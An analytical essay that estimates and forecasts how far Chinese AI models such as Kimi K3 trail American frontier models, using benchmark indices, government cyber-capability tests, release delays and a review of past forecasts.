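The British and American governments tested K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5.

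K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. Whether it had reached this capability depends on how reliable a model has to be. A customer would have little use for a tool that works a tenth of the time, but an attacker who can try 20 times without being caught would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Cost also affects the comparison. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 but only slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A business with a fixed budget may get better results from a Chinese model than an American one, while a government worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know the best score regardless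 of cost.

### Public lag and true lag

All these figures compare models that developers have announced or released. Developers usually have a model for some time before that, and if their delays differ, the public lag is wrong by the difference:

public lag = true lag + rival's delay before release − leader's delay before release

Suppose the public lag is six months, the leader waits five months before releasing a model, and the rival waits one. The true lag is then 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 months. If both waited the same time, the public lag would equal the true lag.

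Outsiders know how long the leader took to release some of its models after its staff began using them. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of a security project called Glasswing. Ordinary customers got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The delay was six weeks or three and a half months, depending on which release counts. February is also an uncertain starting point, because Anthropic may have continued to train the model after its staff began using it.

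Estimates of Chinese developers' delays are mostly guesswork. One forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, puts the public gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index in April. The writer then estimates the true gap at about six months, reasoning that Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, while Anthropic already had Mythos in February.

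This argument confuses how long Moonshot took to match Opus 4.6 with how far ahead Anthropic was. To correct the lag behind Opus 4.6, an analyst needs to know how long Anthropic held that model back before release. Mythos is evidence that Anthropic was further ahead than its public models showed, but it doesn't change that lag.

The public lag could also be longer than the true one if Chinese developers began to hold back their best models for safety or secrecy while American developers released theirs quickly. In late 2026 the public lag is much more likely to be shorter than the true one, because American developers are keeping very capable models internal.

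### Looking back and looking forward

A rival's lag is usually measured as the time since the leader was at the rival's current level. A forecaster needs to estimate how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. These two periods are the same only if both sides improve at the same steady pace, so a rival that is six months behind may take more or less than six months to catch up to that level.

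Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year. The leader was at the rival's current level six months ago, and the rival will reach the leader's current level in six months. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year, perhaps because AI is doing more of its research. A year later it is 21 points ahead. It gained those 21 points in the last nine months, but the rival will need 18 months to gain them. An analyst who used only the usual, backward-looking measure would think the rival had slipped by three months, even though the time it needs to reach the leader's current level had tripled from six months to 18.

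### A worked forecast

Mythos Preview is a good subject for a forecast because outsiders know roughly when Anthropic had it and how capable it was. An analyst in mid-July 2026, just after K3's release, might want to predict when a Chinese developer will release a model as good. The simplest method is to add past lags to the date Anthropic had Mythos Preview. In Epoch's data, those lags range from four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

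The range should be wider than the record suggests, because conditions have changed since 2025. A chip shortage could slow Chinese developers, especially if Mythos is as large as rumoured. American developers could make distillation harder. A Chinese developer could also keep a model like that to itself for a while, as Anthropic did. The adjustments below are rough guesses.

| | Early | Central | Late |
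|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Past public lag | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Fewer chips, less distillation | none | 2 months | 6 months |
| Chinese developer holds the model back | none | none | 2 months |
| Chinese developer releases an equal | August 2026 | January 2027 | February 2028 |

A second method starts from Moonshot's latest model, K3. It scored about 155.5 on Epoch's index, by scaling01's calculation, and Mythos Preview scored about 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so it would need nearly five months to close the 5.5-point gap and would catch up in early December 2026. If a chip shortage halved its pace, it would catch up at the start of May 2027. Both dates are within the first method's range, though the two methods aren't fully independent because both use Epoch's index.

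scaling01's own forecast extends the trend for all Chinese developers and arrives at 7 March 2027, with a 90 percent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. This range is narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in the Chinese trend line. Mythos Preview's score is uncertain too, since scaling01 had to convert it from Anthropic's own version of the index, and could be anywhere from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, a true score of 166 would add more than four months. The range also leaves out any change in chip supply.

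This forecast concerns a public release, so outsiders can check it. To estimate when a Chinese developer first has such a model internally, an analyst would subtract the developer's release delay, perhaps a month, but nobody outside the company could check that estimate.

### Capabilities that nobody has reached

Mythos Preview already existed, so Chinese developers knew that such a model was possible and could learn from its published results and later from Fable 5's answers. The CIA's bomb analysts had the same advantage in 1947, when they could use the American project as a timetable. When nobody has reached a capability, such as AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, the analyst has to forecast when the leader will reach it and then add the lag.

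Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, estimating when the leader will build such an AI. Suppose that date could be off by two years in either direction and the lag by five months. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(24² + 5²), or about 24.5 months. Even perfect knowledge of the lag would reduce this by only about two weeks. Confidence about when China will have such an AI therefore depends mostly on how well we can predict when the leader will.

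An analyst who estimates the rival's date by adding a lag to the leader's date assumes that today's leader will get there first. That is reasonable for the next small improvement but less safe for a capability that depends on a new idea. For such a capability, the analyst should give some probability to the rival getting there first, even if the rival has been behind every time so far.

### How forecasts of Chinese progress have done

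When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead of Chinese AI, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). GPT-4 came out the following March, and a Chinese model passed it 14 months later. A forecast that added three years to GPT-4's release date would have been nearly two years too late.

DeepSeek's R1 was a bigger shock. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind after it. Epoch's figures do not support such a large jump, since they never show a lag of more than 14 months. R1 was a shock partly because people had overestimated how far behind China was.

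The method in the worked forecast would not have done well either, because one past lag is too little to base a range on. An analyst who took GPT-4's 14 months as the normal lag would have expected a Chinese model to match o1 in February 2026. R1 appeared 13 months before that, and by DeepSeek's figures it was already slightly better than o1. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists R1's scores as 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2 on a mathematics competition and 49.2 to 48.9 on fixing software. On Epoch's broader index, R1 scored below o1, and Alibaba's Qwen3 was the model that passed o1, in July 2025. By that measure, the forecast would have been about seven months too late.

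Some forecasts made after R1 instead overestimated Chinese progress. In May 2025 Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. But by December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, predicted that a Chinese developer would take first place on a major ranking. K3 came closest, but it was third on Artificial Analysis's index, and the web page design ranking it led was too narrow to count as a major one.

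K3 surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, including CAISI's estimate of eight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks". Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* repeated the phrase. Compared with CAISI's estimate, K3 was more than six months early on Artificial Analysis's index but only about three months early on Epoch's.

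Much of that difference comes from changing the measure. CAISI's eight months came from a set of tests, some of them held out, while K3's six weeks came from an index of mostly practical tasks. People who stayed with Epoch's index had little reason to be surprised. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, pointed out that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. K3 scored just above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about five months old. Epoch's average lag of seven months would have predicted a Chinese model equal to GPT-5.3-Codex in early September, so the forecast was less than two months too late.

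In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with K3's arrival ten weeks later, but K3 didn't show that Amodei was wrong. Its strengths were in programming and office work, and the government tests a week after its release showed that it was well behind at hacking.

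K3's ranking also fell quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Z.ai released its improved GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Because each side releases a major model every few months, the public lag can halve or double within a season without any lasting change in either side's pace.

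### Is the gap wider or narrower than the tests show?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that K3 left China about as far behind the United States as before. In an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), he put the lag at six to eight months and said that Moonshot had kept up by using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models, as the White House alleges. If so, China's position depends on things the United States might be able to cut off. McGuire favours tighter chip controls, and his account supports that policy, but he also made a testable prediction that the American lead will be larger in a year.

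scaling01 gives several further reasons to think that the tests understate the gap. The best American models were still unreleased in July. K3 is probably larger than some of the models it beats, so matching them is less impressive than it looks. American developers may also spend a month or so longer on safety testing. And a country with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model, which no test of a single copy would reveal.

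Comparing models by usefulness gives a lag similar to the longer estimates. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, suggested ignoring scores and asking when open models would become as useful for long programming jobs as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was in late 2025. In a piece carried by PodRocket, he said there was still no open equivalent after five or six months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as Anthropic's models. If K3 was the first open model to pass Lambert's test, it did so nearly eight months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Developers would find it hard to tune a model to pass this test, because customers have to find the model worth using, but people will disagree about when a model passes.

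Lambert thought that K3 had narrowed the gap, and in his newsletter, Interconnects, he cut his estimate from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. He argued that distillation could explain only a small part of K3's quality, and that Moonshot had solved many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources. Moonshot says that K3's design and training get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of computing as its predecessor's. If Chinese developers are that much more efficient, more chips would help them a great deal, and a forecast that assumes a permanent chip shortage would put the catch-up date too late.

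Lambert also suggests a less flattering explanation for the efficiency: catching up is cheaper than inventing, because a follower can skip the ideas that failed. Its low costs are then evidence that it can stay a few months behind, but much weaker evidence that it could lead.

The British government's AI Security Institute has also seen the gap narrow. According to The Decoder, it put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Ylli Bajraktari, who led the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, spoke alongside Sullivan at Harvard and agreed that America was ahead, but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

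The latest evidence is mixed. In October Bloomberg Intelligence recorded its smallest gap yet. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The window in which scaling01 predicted a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview opens on 28 December 2026, and McGuire's prediction can be checked in the summer of 2027.
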